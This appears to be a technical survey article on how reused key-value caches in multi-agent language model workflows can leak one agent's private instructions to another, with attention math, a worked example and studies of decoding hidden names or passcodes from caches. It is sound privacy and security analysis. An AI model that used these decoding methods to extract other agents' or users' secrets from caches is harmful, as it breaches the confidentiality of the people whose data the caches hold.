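# Information leakage through reused key-value caches in multi-agent language model workflows

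## How language model agents share messages and why their encodings are cached

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. A program picks one fragment, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many applications now split a job among several calls to such a model. For example, one call proposes a solution, another criticizes it, and a later one chooses what to return. An *agent* is a call, or a series of calls, with its own role, instructions and view of the conversation. A *workflow* is the program that runs the agents and controls which messages each one receives. Often all the agents in a workflow use the same model with different instructions.

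Agents usually exchange messages as plain text. The sender has already computed an internal numerical encoding of its message, but the receiver must compute another. Some recent systems avoid this duplicate work by letting the receiver use the sender's stored encoding. This creates a confidentiality problem, because the encoding also depends on the sender's private instructions and reasoning. *Information leakage* occurs when the receiver can learn more about that private text from the encoding than from the message's words.

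### Tokens, attention and the key-value cache

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models). It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of *layers* then revises in sequence. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives 12 to 96 layers as the common range, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 126. The model uses the top layer's vector for the last token to compute the probabilities for the next one.

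Much of the information that the layers add to a word's vector comes from its context. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a chicken didn't cross the road "because it was too tired", and "it" means the chicken. If "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" means the road. A model that processes text from left to right computes its vector for "it" before reaching the adjective, so that vector may contain information about both the chicken and the road.

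*Attention* is the operation that brings this material in. At each layer the model multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors. The *query* represents the token as the one now gathering information. The *key* is what later tokens compare their queries with, and the *value* is what the token contributes to them. For token i, and for every token j up to and including i, the model computes

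score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The model multiplies this output by another matrix, adds the result to the token's vector, processes the sum further and passes it to the next layer. Each layer runs many such computations, called *heads*, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices.

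Attention is the only step that moves information between token vectors. Engineers can therefore use a *mask* to block chosen direct routes between tokens. The mask sets the attention scores for those routes to minus infinity so that softmax gives them zero weight. A standard left-to-right model always uses a mask that stops each token from attending to later ones.

That mask also makes storage possible. Since later tokens can't affect an earlier one, its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The model reuses them for every new token, so it keeps them in memory, in the *key-value cache*. It doesn't store queries because it uses each one only while processing that token. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the attention work of generating n tokens grows as n³ without a cache and as n² with one.

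A cache takes far more memory than the text it encodes, because it holds a key vector and a value vector for each token in every head of every layer. LLaMA 2-13B has 40 layers, 40 heads per layer and 128 numbers per vector. At two bytes per number, its cache takes about 820 kilobytes for a single token and 6.7 gigabytes for a sequence of 8,192. Newer models use less memory, and *RebaseKV* (Qin, M S and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 56 kilobytes per token for Qwen2.5-7B. By comparison, a token's index in the vocabulary fits in three bytes.

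### Prefill and decoding

A call to a model has two phases. In *prefill*, the model encodes the text that the caller supplies, and it can process these tokens in parallel because all of them are known at the start. In *decoding*, it produces new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The model caches keys and values in both phases, so when it writes a message, it also encodes that message in the context in which it was written.

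Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, so arithmetic speed limits it. Decoding fetches the model's parameters and the whole cache for each token but does little arithmetic with them, so memory speed usually limits it. Users notice prefill as *time to first token*, the wait before any output appears. *KVCOMM* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters takes about 430 milliseconds to prefill a 3,000-token prompt on one H100, a data-center graphics processor.

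Long conversations would make this wait much worse if the server processed every turn from scratch. The model keeps no memory between requests, so Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, re-sends the full context with every new message, according to the tool's *prompt caching* page. Providers avoid most of the repeated work with *prefix caching*. If two prompts begin with the same tokens, the keys and values for that shared beginning are identical, and the server can reuse them without changing what the model computes. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of "I like dogs" and "I like cats", which share their first two entries. OpenAI stores the key and value vectors themselves and requires the entire prefix to match. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input on most of its models, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1, according to its *Prompt caching* page.

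### Why text handoff encodes a message again and again

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, run on the same model and negotiate the sale of a car. Alice's system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of her context, includes the lowest price her client will accept, and Bob's includes the highest price his client will pay. Each agent writes a private plan before they exchange public messages.

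As the model decodes Alice's first message, it also encodes it, with her instructions and plan in the cache. The workflow then copies the text into Bob's prompt, after his own instructions and plan, and the model encodes the same tokens again during prefill. The workflow passes Bob's reply to Alice in the same way. This method is called *text handoff* because the agents share only the text, which the receiver encodes in its own context.

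Prefix caching lets each agent reuse only its own past context. On Bob's second turn, everything up to his previous reply is an exact prefix of his new prompt, so the model prefills only Alice's latest message. It can't reuse that message's encoding from Alice's cache because her prompt and Bob's differ from their first instructions onward. With two agents, the model therefore encodes every public message twice. With M agents who all read one another, the model encodes each message once for its author and once for each of the M − 1 readers, so a round in which everyone speaks requires M(M − 1) repeat encodings. Ye and colleagues give the same quadratic growth.

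Engineers often encounter this obstacle. Qin and colleagues trace it to the role instructions at the head of each agent's prompt, and *MORTIS* (2026) identifies the same cause in a fact-checking program that makes four kinds of call, all containing the same claim. In the social simulations that *TokenDance* (2026) covers, the agents' private histories differ in length, so shared text appears at different positions. *RelayCaching* (2026) describes a software workflow in which an architect's specification goes to a developer and the developer's code goes to a reviewer, with a fresh prefill at each step.

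### Prompt Choreography

*Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (Bai and Eisner, 2025) describes the leakage problem most directly. It was first released in December 2025, and the final version (Bai and Eisner, 2026) is in volume 14 of the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The system it presents, Prompt Choreography, is built around a single key-value cache that all agents in a workflow share. Bai and Eisner compare the usual arrangement to a computer in which every process has private memory and must copy any data it shares, and theirs to shared memory, in which each process gets its own view of a common store.

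The developer works with two functions. `prefill` takes a text and adds its encoding to the cache. `decode` takes a short header, such as "To Alice:", and generates the rest of the message. Both return an identifier for the new message, and both require a list of *parents*, the earlier messages to which the new one may attend. The developer can also say where in the prompt each parent should sit. In the car sale the calls would run as follows:

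1. Prefill Alice's system prompt, then decode her plan with that prompt as its parent. Do the same for Bob.
2. Decode Alice's first message, with her system prompt and her plan as parents.
3. Decode Bob's reply, with his system prompt, his plan and Alice's message as parents.

In the third step, the model starts decoding almost immediately because the keys and values of Alice's message are already in the cache. Under text handoff, it would have to prefill her message first.

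A mask enforces the list of parents by letting tokens in the new message attend only to the parent messages and to earlier tokens of the same message. This works even when tokens from different messages are interleaved in memory. For example, if the model decodes "I have a fat dog" and "She loves cats" in parallel, memory holds the tokens in the order "I She have loves a cats fat dog". Each token has a label for its message and its logical position, and the program builds the mask from these labels.

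Alice's message follows her instructions and plan, and Bob's private text may be longer or shorter than hers, so the message may start at a different position in his context. The models that Bai and Eisner use encode position by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's position, a scheme called rotary position embedding. These angles affect the score between a query and a key only through their difference, which is proportional to the distance between the tokens. To move a token from position j to position j′, the program rotates its stored key through a further angle proportional to j′ − j. Values are not rotated, so the program leaves them unchanged.

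Rotation takes far less computation than encoding the message again, but it corrects only the position. Qin and colleagues use it when one agent reuses another's cache, and observe that the vectors in deep layers still reflect the preceding agent's role.

Bai and Eisner's design is based on the assumption that the whole cache fits in the graphics processor's memory and that calls follow one another quickly, with no pause for a person or a slow tool to answer. They suggest that a server could move an idle cache to ordinary memory, but they didn't test this.

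### How much time it saves

Bai and Eisner timed three workflows on 30 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. In iterative debate, agents argue in turn over a shared history. Tree of Thoughts generates several candidate solutions in parallel and has several voters choose among them. In parallel debate, three agents answer at the same time and then revise after reading one another. The baseline already used prefix caching, and the choreographed runs had to output the same tokens as the baseline, so the comparison isolates speed. (Accuracy is another matter: it fell for the Llama model they mainly tested, until they fine-tuned it.)

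| Workflow | Speedup in time to first token | Speedup of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative debate | 2.0× | 1.036× |
| Tree of Thoughts | 3.5× | 1.031× |
| Parallel debate | 6.2× | 1.027× |

The values in the first column depend on how much text the baseline must encode repeatedly. In parallel debate, it must encode all the other agents' messages again for each agent, while in iterative debate it only has to encode the opponent's last turn.

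The values in the second column barely differ, and they trend slightly in the opposite direction. Bai and Eisner attribute the small overall gains to Amdahl's law. Under this law, if one part of a job takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (1 − p + p/s) times faster. Applying the formula to the ratios for each workflow puts the wait for first tokens at roughly 3 percent of the baseline's running time in parallel debate and about 7 percent in iterative debate. Nearly all the rest is decoding, which cache reuse does not affect, so removing the wait entirely in parallel debate would have sped up the run by only about 3 percent.

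That is a weak reason to share caches among agents with secrets. The case for sharing is stronger when agents read a lot and write little. When Bai and Eisner varied the number of candidates and voters in Tree of Thoughts, some configurations ran 2.2 times faster from start to finish, because the system no longer had to re-encode the candidates before the vote. Surprisingly, the gains were greatest with only two or four candidates, and Bai and Eisner tentatively suggest that this is partly due to how the work maps onto the graphics processor. A shorter time to first token is also useful in itself when a person is waiting for each agent to start.

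In the car sale, the mask stops Bob's reply tokens from attending to Alice's plan or to her system prompt, which contains her client's lowest price, as the developer intended. But his tokens do attend to the keys and values of her message, which the model computed while attending to both the prompt and the plan. With text handoff, Bob would have encoded her words himself. With the shared cache, he reads Alice's own encoding of them, which may contain information from her private text that he can use.

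## How private context gets into the encoding of a public message

Alice might write "My client is asking $9,000" whether her client's lowest price is $7,000 or $8,500. Bob can't tell the two cases apart by reading the text, but the cached encodings of her words differ.

### From the first layer to the second

Let xᵢ(ℓ) be the *state* of token i, meaning its vector as it enters layer ℓ. At the bottom, xᵢ(1) is the vector that the model looks up for that entry in its vocabulary, so it is the same wherever the token appears. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the steps that follow in a standard model. For one attention head, the key and value are

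kᵢ(ℓ) = Rᵢ Wₖ(ℓ) N(xᵢ(ℓ))

vᵢ(ℓ) = Wᵥ(ℓ) N(xᵢ(ℓ))

Here N rescales the state to a standard size, Wₖ and Wᵥ are the learned matrices for keys and values, and Rᵢ is the rotation for position i. The layer then adds the output of attention to the state, followed by the output of a *feed-forward network* F, which processes each token separately:

yᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ) + Wₒ(ℓ) Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(ℓ) vⱼ(ℓ)

xᵢ(ℓ + 1) = yᵢ(ℓ) + F(N(yᵢ(ℓ)))

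The sum covers token i and every earlier token that the mask allows, and Wₒ is one more learned matrix.

In these equations, a token's key and value are fixed functions of its state and position. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In layers that attend to the whole context, the keys and values they recomputed from the states matched the cached ones bit for bit. Private information can therefore reach a message's cached encoding only through the states of the message's tokens.

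The first-layer key and value of "asking" contain no private context, because they depend only on the word and its position, whatever the system prompt says. First-layer attention then adds to the state of "asking" a weighted sum of the values of all the tokens before it, including those in Alice's instructions and plan. The model computes the second-layer key and value from this mixed state. Second-layer attention adds values from earlier tokens whose states are also mixtures, and this repeats at every later layer.

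### The difference between the conditioned and the clean encoding

Let S be the private text. Write vᵢ(ℓ | S) for a value in the conditioned encoding and vᵢ(ℓ | ∅) for the value of the same token in the clean encoding, which the model would compute without S. The two encodings differ by

Δvᵢ(ℓ) = vᵢ(ℓ | S) − vᵢ(ℓ | ∅)

Δkᵢ(ℓ) = kᵢ(ℓ | S) − kᵢ(ℓ | ∅)

with both keys rotated to the same position. At layer 1, both differences are zero.

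It is possible to say exactly how first-layer attention creates a difference. Let a be the total weight that token i gives to the private tokens, p the weighted average of their values, and c the attention output that token i would have without them. Taking the private tokens away makes softmax scale up the remaining weights, but it leaves their proportions alone. So, for one head,

conditioned output = a p + (1 − a) c

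which differs from the clean output by a(p − c). Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so a is never exactly zero, and the difference disappears only if p happens to equal c.

From layer 2 upward, Δk changes how strongly Bob's tokens attend to each word of the message, and Δv changes the information they get from it.

A difference between the conditioned and clean encodings is necessary for leakage but not sufficient. If Alice had the same private instructions in every run, the two encodings would differ in the same way each time, and Bob would learn nothing from the difference. A formal definition of leakage therefore has to capture whether the encoding changes when the private text changes.

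### A worked example with two layers

Suppose Alice and Bob play a game in which each must cooperate or defect. One token in Alice's private prompt holds a number s in one coordinate of its state, where s is +1 if her instructions are to cooperate and −1 if they are to defect. Her message is a single public token that holds 0 in that coordinate. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the value matrices copy the coordinate unchanged and the model has no rescaling or feed-forward network.

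The private token holds s, which is +1 or −1, in a coordinate where the other tokens hold 0. At layer 1, the public token attends to the private token with weight 0.2 and to the other tokens with a total weight of 0.8. Its state in that coordinate becomes 0.2s, so its second-layer value is +0.2 or −0.2.

Bob's program lets him attend to the public token but not to the private one. At layer 2, the token from which he makes his decision puts a weight of 0.5 on the public token and the rest on tokens that hold 0, so he reads +0.1 or −0.1. Suppose the model multiplies this number by 4 to get z, his *logit* for cooperating. The logistic function turns z into the probability that he cooperates, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

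| Quantity | s = +1 | s = −1 | Clean encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public token's first-layer value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public token's second-layer value | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| What Bob reads at weight 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bob's logit for cooperating | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Probability that Bob cooperates | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Bob receives the same word in all three columns. With a clean encoding, his choice is independent of Alice's instructions. With the conditioned encoding, if an onlooker starts out thinking the two instructions are equally likely, seeing Bob cooperate should raise their estimate of the chance that Alice was told to cooperate from 50 to 60 percent.

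In a real model, the signal would be spread over many coordinates, heads and layers. Some of it would cancel out, and later layers could amplify the rest or leave it unused. For leakage to change behavior, the sender's layers must write the private information into the message's encoding, and the receiver's layers must respond to it. The second condition is easier to meet when both agents run on the same model, because training has fitted that model's upper layers to the kinds of states its lower layers produce.

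### Why hiding the private tokens is not enough

In the example, the mask kept Bob's weight on the private token at zero from the start, but he still ended up at 0.60 or 0.40.

In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty when trying to remove a passage, such as a malicious instruction, from a cache after the model has processed the text that follows it. The unwanted passage can affect later output directly, when a new token attends to the passage's keys and values. It can also affect output indirectly, when a new token attends to the text that came afterward, because the model computed that text's keys and values while attending to the unwanted passage.

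One of Li and colleagues' simple baselines, delete-and-shift, drops the unwanted text's keys and values and rotates the later keys to close the gap. Prompt Choreography has the same effect on Alice's plan, since new tokens can no longer attend to the plan directly and the message moves to a new position. But Li and colleagues point out that the remaining keys and values are still contaminated by the deleted text.

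The exact remedy is to run prefill again on everything after the deleted text. The amount of computation depends on the length of what follows, even if the deleted part was short. For Alice's message, this remedy amounts to text handoff. Cache reuse saves time by skipping this computation, which would have replaced her encoding with one free of her private context.

Rotating the keys to a new position doesn't help either. The matrix R that carries out the rotation is *orthogonal*, meaning that RᵀR is the identity matrix, so multiplying by Rᵀ recovers the original key exactly. A rotation also preserves every length:

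|R Δk| = |Δk|

If two possible lowest prices produce different keys for "asking", rotating those keys to a new position leaves the distance between them unchanged. Rotation doesn't apply to the values. It makes the first-layer keys identical to the ones Bob would have computed himself, because only position could differ at that layer. At higher layers, the keys and values still depend on the private context.

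### How leakage passes along a chain of messages

In an appendix, Bai and Eisner describe the problem as a loss of *conditional independence*. They treat a workflow as a graph in which each message depends on its parents. Under text handoff, a message depends on its more distant ancestors only through the text of its parents. Someone who knows the text of Alice's message and the rest of Bob's context can't predict Bob's reply any better by also learning her plan. With a shared cache, this holds only for someone who knows the encoding of her message, which depends on her plan.

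Bob also computes an encoding of his reply, and he attends to Alice's encoding as he does so. Suppose that a third agent, Carol, chooses whether to cooperate or defect after reading Bob's reply, and that his reply is the only message from either of them among her parents. In the two-layer example, Bob's token ends layer 2 with +0.1 or −0.1 in the coordinate. If Carol gives that token a weight of 0.5 in a third layer, she reads +0.05 or −0.05. With the same multiplier of 4, she then cooperates with probability 0.55 or 0.45, even though she has seen neither Alice's instructions nor Alice's message.

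The signal shrinks here because each step multiplies it by an attention weight below one. It need not shrink in a real model, because the learned matrices can enlarge a signal and many tokens can carry it at once. *LCGuard* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which information is "embedded, transformed, and propagated" through internal representations when agents exchange caches.

Each step from one message to the next takes one layer, because a token at layer ℓ can only read what other tokens had gathered by the end of layer ℓ − 1. A model with 36 layers therefore allows at most 36 such steps. But information can also pass from the encodings into the text. Once Alice's private instruction has influenced Bob's choice of words, every later reader can pick up that influence from the words, however long the chain is and even if the rest of the workflow uses text handoff.

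A message can therefore be affected by the private text of any ancestor it can reach through cached encodings, so a developer who checks only its parents may miss some sources.

### How much of the earlier context later tokens store

The equations show that private context will almost always leave some trace, but not how large the trace is or whether it holds a name, a number or only a vague tendency. Experimental results are mixed.

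Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) report the clearest positive result in *KV-Repurpose*. Their system caches documents for reuse in later requests and rotates the keys to suit each new position. During development, they noticed that the model sometimes reproduced information that had come before a cached document. To test this, they used 50 common American and 50 common Japanese surnames. For each surname, they gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a prompt that began with "My name is" and the surname, followed by a document. They kept only the document's encoding, inserted it into a new request that didn't contain the name, and asked the model for the user's name.

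The model produced the right surname for 35 of the 100. When Ikeda and colleagues built the caches without the opening sentence, it produced none of them, which is strong evidence that the names came from the document's encoding. They counted a name as leaked if any of three attempts succeeded, so the success rate for a single attempt is between 12 and 35 percent. The original prompt also asked the model to recall the name. They state that they cached only the document, but their template places this request inside the same delimiters as the document. If the cache included the request, the request's tokens would have been especially likely to encode the name, and the cache of an ordinary document might contain less information about it.

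In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much less storage in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They put 100 famous names into five templates that gave a name and then asked for it, such as "Einstein is my friend" followed by a question about the friend's name. In one test they blocked the final token's attention to the name but let it attend to everything else, which puts it in much the same position as Bob. Almost all the answers gave a wrong name or no name. The words after "Einstein" had attended to it, but they generally hadn't stored it in a form the model could use to produce the name.

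The one exception was when He and colleagues added a short description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". The number of correct answers then rose substantially, although most answers were still wrong. The description doesn't identify Einstein, so the model can't simply have guessed the name. False descriptions didn't help, and "a human", which is true of everyone, barely helped. A later token seems more likely to store an earlier name if the token is closely associated with what the name refers to. This is a little worrying for Alice, because her messages will usually be about the same things as her private instructions.

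In the reverse test, the final token could attend to the name, but the other tokens could not. Almost half the answers gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell", and in two of the templates many answers were wrong. In those two, the final token attended less to the name than before. Letting the other tokens attend to the name in only the fifth and sixth layers undid much of the damage. This suggests that the other tokens had carried information that mostly helped the final token attend to the name. Bob could probably do little with such information, because the private text is hidden from him.

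These two studies are compatible. They used different models, prompts and lengths of text, and in both, most attempts to produce a hidden name failed. Reproducing an exact name is also a demanding test, and less information could still affect Bob. In the game, his behavior would shift if Alice's encoding carried a single number that reflected her intention. In the car sale, he would gain from a hint that her client is flexible, even if he never learned the price.

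*LLM-Microscope* (2025) measured how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from each token in random Wikipedia passages. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from determiners such as "the", prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives. The full stop at the end of Alice's message may therefore hold more of her private context than the word "client" does, so a developer who looked for leaks only in the meaningful words could miss them.

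However, a trained decoder can sometimes extract information that the model itself never uses. *When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026), a paper on agents that keep a cache while serving several clients, makes this point about *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal vectors. It uses probes to find where the cache holds a client's goal, then removes that part of the cache to see whether the model changes whose goal it follows. The removal step is the relevant one for predicting what Bob will do.

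In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the keys and values that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had cached for each text into a single vector, then used the vectors to sort the texts into categories. On one data set this method scored 0.59, against 0.95 for a model built for such tasks. The cache therefore contains usable meaning, even after averaging. But the average includes information about each token itself, so it doesn't isolate what is stored about earlier text.

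### Whether training encourages storage

A language model learns to predict the next token, so it may seem odd that it would store anything else. The reason lies in how training adjusts the parameters. Suppose for a moment that the model had separate parameters θᵢ at each position i, and let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j. The total adjustment, or *gradient*, is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

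Because of the terms with j > i, training favors computations at one position that reduce errors at later ones. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also notes that a token's vector receives gradient from the prediction of every token after it.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, used this formula to distinguish two explanations for what models store. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position only because it will be useful later. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. They tested this by training "myopic" models without the terms for j > i.

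In an artificial task that nearly required advance preparation, ordinary training brought the error close to zero, while the myopic models did little better than always answering zero. But on real language, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 when Wu and colleagues removed all access to past keys and values. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of attending to earlier tokens, which favors the breadcrumbs hypothesis. However, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in a series of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

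*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a larger role for pre-caching. In very small models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the error from 2.53 to 3.29, but it had little effect on how well the models represented simple syntax, such as parts of speech. The two teams used different data and cut the gradient in different places. Wu and colleagues still let later errors train the matrices that produce keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that too. The stricter cut may account for some of the larger gap.

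Rofin and colleagues also identify a third cause, *circuit sharing*. A real model uses the same parameters at every position, so when it learns a computation that is useful at one position, it tends to repeat that computation at others where it isn't useful. They demonstrate this with a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's states represented even squares that had no bearing on which moves were legal next, though less accurately than the squares that mattered. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to the representation of these irrelevant squares, but the direct reward for predicting the next move had no measurable effect.

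The effect on Bob is the same whichever of these causes put private context into Alice's encoding. Ordinary training never penalizes a token's encoding for holding more context than later tokens should have, because in a normal training text any token that can attend to a message can also attend to whatever came before it. This may also be why Qwen3-8B stored so few names. When later tokens can attend to "Einstein" directly, storing copies of the name in the words that follow it adds little.

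## What counts as information leakage

Alice's private context almost always leaves some trace in the encoding of her message, but it also shapes the words themselves. Bai and Eisner had two agents play a game in which each must cooperate or defect, and in some runs they gave Alice secret orders. Bob cooperated in 87.7 percent of games when her orders were to cooperate and in 72.8 percent when they were to defect. These figures are for text handoff, where Bob received only Alice's words, so the cache can't have caused the gap. A definition of leakage therefore has to count only what the cache reveals beyond the words.

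### What the encoding adds to the words

Let S be Alice's private text, T the words of her message and C the cached encoding of those words. Uncertainty about S can be measured in bits by its *entropy*:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The *mutual information* I(S; T) = H(S) − H(S | T) is the average amount by which reading T reduces that uncertainty. A standard identity, the chain rule, splits what the words and the encoding reveal together:

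I(S; T, C) = I(S; T) + I(S; C | T)

The left side is everything that someone holding both the words and the encoding could learn about Alice's private text. I(S; T) is the part the words reveal on their own, which text handoff also reveals. The leak is I(S; C | T), which equals H(S | T) − H(S | T, C) and measures what the encoding adds for someone who has already read the words.

Suppose Alice's client has a lowest price of $7,000, $7,500, $8,000 or $8,500, all equally likely, so Bob starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Alice opens at $9,000 if the price is one of the lower two and at $9,500 otherwise. Bob learns from her offer which pair the price is in, so I(S; T) is 1 bit. If he can then use her encoding to tell the two remaining prices apart, the leak is the remaining 1 bit. If the encoding only moves the odds between them from 50–50 to 75–25, the leak is 0.19 bits.

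A clean encoding of her message always has a leak of zero, because the model computes it from the words alone and anyone with the words could do the same. The conditioned encoding depends on both S and T and can leak at most H(S | T), the uncertainty about S that remains after Bob reads the words. It also can't leak a secret that appears nowhere in the text that produced it. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), a paper on guessing games, points out that a cache holds nothing beyond the tokens that produced it. If a model "decides" on a number without writing it down, the cache has no record of the choice.

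An experiment in *MEMENTO* (2026) comes close to isolating the leak term. The paper's models summarize each block of their reasoning and then hide the block from later tokens. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and kept the existing summary, which was unrelated to the passcode, so I(S; T) was zero. They then trained a small neural network to read the digits from the summary's cached keys and values. With Qwen3-8B, the network got 65 percent of the digits right, against 10 percent by chance. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, implies a leak of at least 6.4 of the passcode's 16.6 bits.

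Some researchers define leakage as everything an agent reveals about its secret, including what its words reveal. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) measures it as the mutual information between an agent's output and its secret. This definition suits a developer who wants to limit all disclosure, but it would count Alice's opening offer as a leak even under text handoff. *LCGuard* also measures the total, using a guess made with no message as the baseline. Its agents exchange no text, so the total includes nothing revealed by words.

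### The graphical model

Bai and Eisner explain where the extra term comes from using the framework in *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022). A *cascade* is a probabilistic program whose variables are strings, at least some of which a language model samples. The program draws each string after the strings it depends on, and a graph records those dependencies as arrows. In Bai and Eisner's version, a prefilled message is a variable with a known value, and a decoded message is a sampled variable.

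Let B be Bob's own private context and R his reply. Under text handoff, the graph is

S → T → R ← B

There is no arrow from S to R, which gives the conditional independence described in the previous section:

P(R | T, B, S) = P(R | T, B)

While the model produces Bob's reply, it computes a new encoding of Alice's message from T and B, without using S.

Prompt Choreography keeps the same arrows and changes what the variables are. Each one is now a string together with its stored encoding, and Bob's reply depends on the encoding. Only a weaker statement is still true:

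P(R | T, C, B, S) = P(R | T, C, B)

These equations depend on some assumptions. T has to include every text from other agents that Bob sees, such as earlier public messages. If the same person briefed both agents, Bob's instructions may already hint at Alice's, and the leak should then be measured as I(S; C | T, B). The random draws behind the two agents' messages must be independent. The program must have no other route from S to R. Cascades allow arbitrary control flow, so a program could end the negotiation as soon as Bob's offer reached Alice's secret price, which would reveal something about that price even with clean encodings. Asif and Amiri make a similar assumption, that upstream secrets affect later agents only through the outputs passed along. With cache reuse, their assumption holds only if "output" includes the encoding.

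In an example from Dohan and colleagues, two agents, also named Alice and Bob, play Twenty Questions. Alice knows a concept, such as "apple", and answers yes or no to Bob's guesses. To prevent leakage, the program replaces any mention of the concept in her answers with the word "concept". This filter is enough for text handoff, because a yes or no gives Bob at most one bit. But if Bob reused Alice's encoding of "Yes", which the model computed with "apple" in view, he could in principle receive the whole word. The filter wouldn't prevent this, because it only changes text that mentions the concept.

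### Information that nobody can extract

Mutual information is an awkward measure of risk because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Similarly, if every possible secret produced a slightly different encoding, I(S; C | T) would equal all the uncertainty about the secret that remained after seeing the words, even if no practical method could recover any of the secret from the encoding.

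Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account. It starts from a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear classifiers. H_V(S | X) is the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X. Hewitt and colleagues extend the measure to what a representation adds to a baseline. If C₀ is the clean encoding of Alice's message, the usable leak is

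I_V(C → S | C₀) = H_V(S | C₀) − H_V(S | C₀, C)

To estimate how much information C adds to the clean encoding C₀, a researcher trains one decoder on C₀ alone and another on both encodings, then subtracts the second decoder's error from the first's. Comparing a decoder trained only on C with one trained only on C₀ could give the wrong answer, because C can add information even if it scores worse on its own. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that holds only the information about a word's part of speech that the word's identity doesn't provide. This representation would score worse on its own than the word's identity would, even though all of its information is new.

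The clean encoding is a better baseline here than the raw words. The two are equivalent for a reader with unlimited computing power, but Xu and colleagues show that computation can create usable information. A simple decoder may recover Alice's tone more easily from any encoding of her message, clean or not, than from a list of tokens. If the raw words were the baseline, the test would count that difference as a leak.

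The result depends on the choice of V. For a hostile engineer with the cache on disk, V might be every network the engineer could train. For Bob, V is the set of computations the model's own layers can perform on the encoding. In either case, a successful decoder gives a lower bound on the leak, but a failed one gives no upper bound.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that an encoding "leaks" may mean any of four things:

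| Claim | Meaning | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | With the words held fixed, changing the secret changes the encoding | None of the others |
| Recoverability | A decoder can produce the secret itself far more often than the words allow | Dependence |
| Influence | With the words held fixed, changing the secret changes what the receiver does | Dependence |
| Disclosure | The receiver states the secret far more often than the words allow | All of the others |

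Influence implies dependence because the secret can affect Bob's reply only through the encoding. His reply can therefore never reveal more about the secret than the encoding does. Disclosure implies recoverability because the receiver is itself a decoder. Disclosure also implies influence, though perhaps only on the answer to the question that elicited the secret. For example, Bob might negotiate exactly as before even if he would name Alice's price when asked.

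*Dependence without recoverability.* As in encryption, the encoding changes with the secret, but no available decoder can recover the secret, such as a price or a name, from it.

*Recoverability without influence.* In the two-layer example from the previous section, a decoder could read Alice's orders perfectly from her public token. But if Bob's layers multiplied what they picked up by 0 instead of 4, he would cooperate half the time whatever her orders were. In research on artificial agents that invent their own signals, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) similarly distinguishes *positive signaling*, where a message depends on what the sender observed or intends, from *positive listening*, where the receiver's behavior depends on the message.

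*Influence without disclosure.* Bai and Eisner found that Bob defected more often when he read Alice's cached messages. But when they asked him to predict her decision, they found no evidence that he had worked out her strategy. The two-layer example shows how weak influence can be even when the leak is complete. The encoding there carries a full bit about Alice's orders, while Bob's choice, at 60 or 40 percent, carries only 0.03 bits. (With just two possible secrets, the line between influence and recoverability does blur, since an onlooker could guess her orders from his choice and be right 60 percent of the time.)

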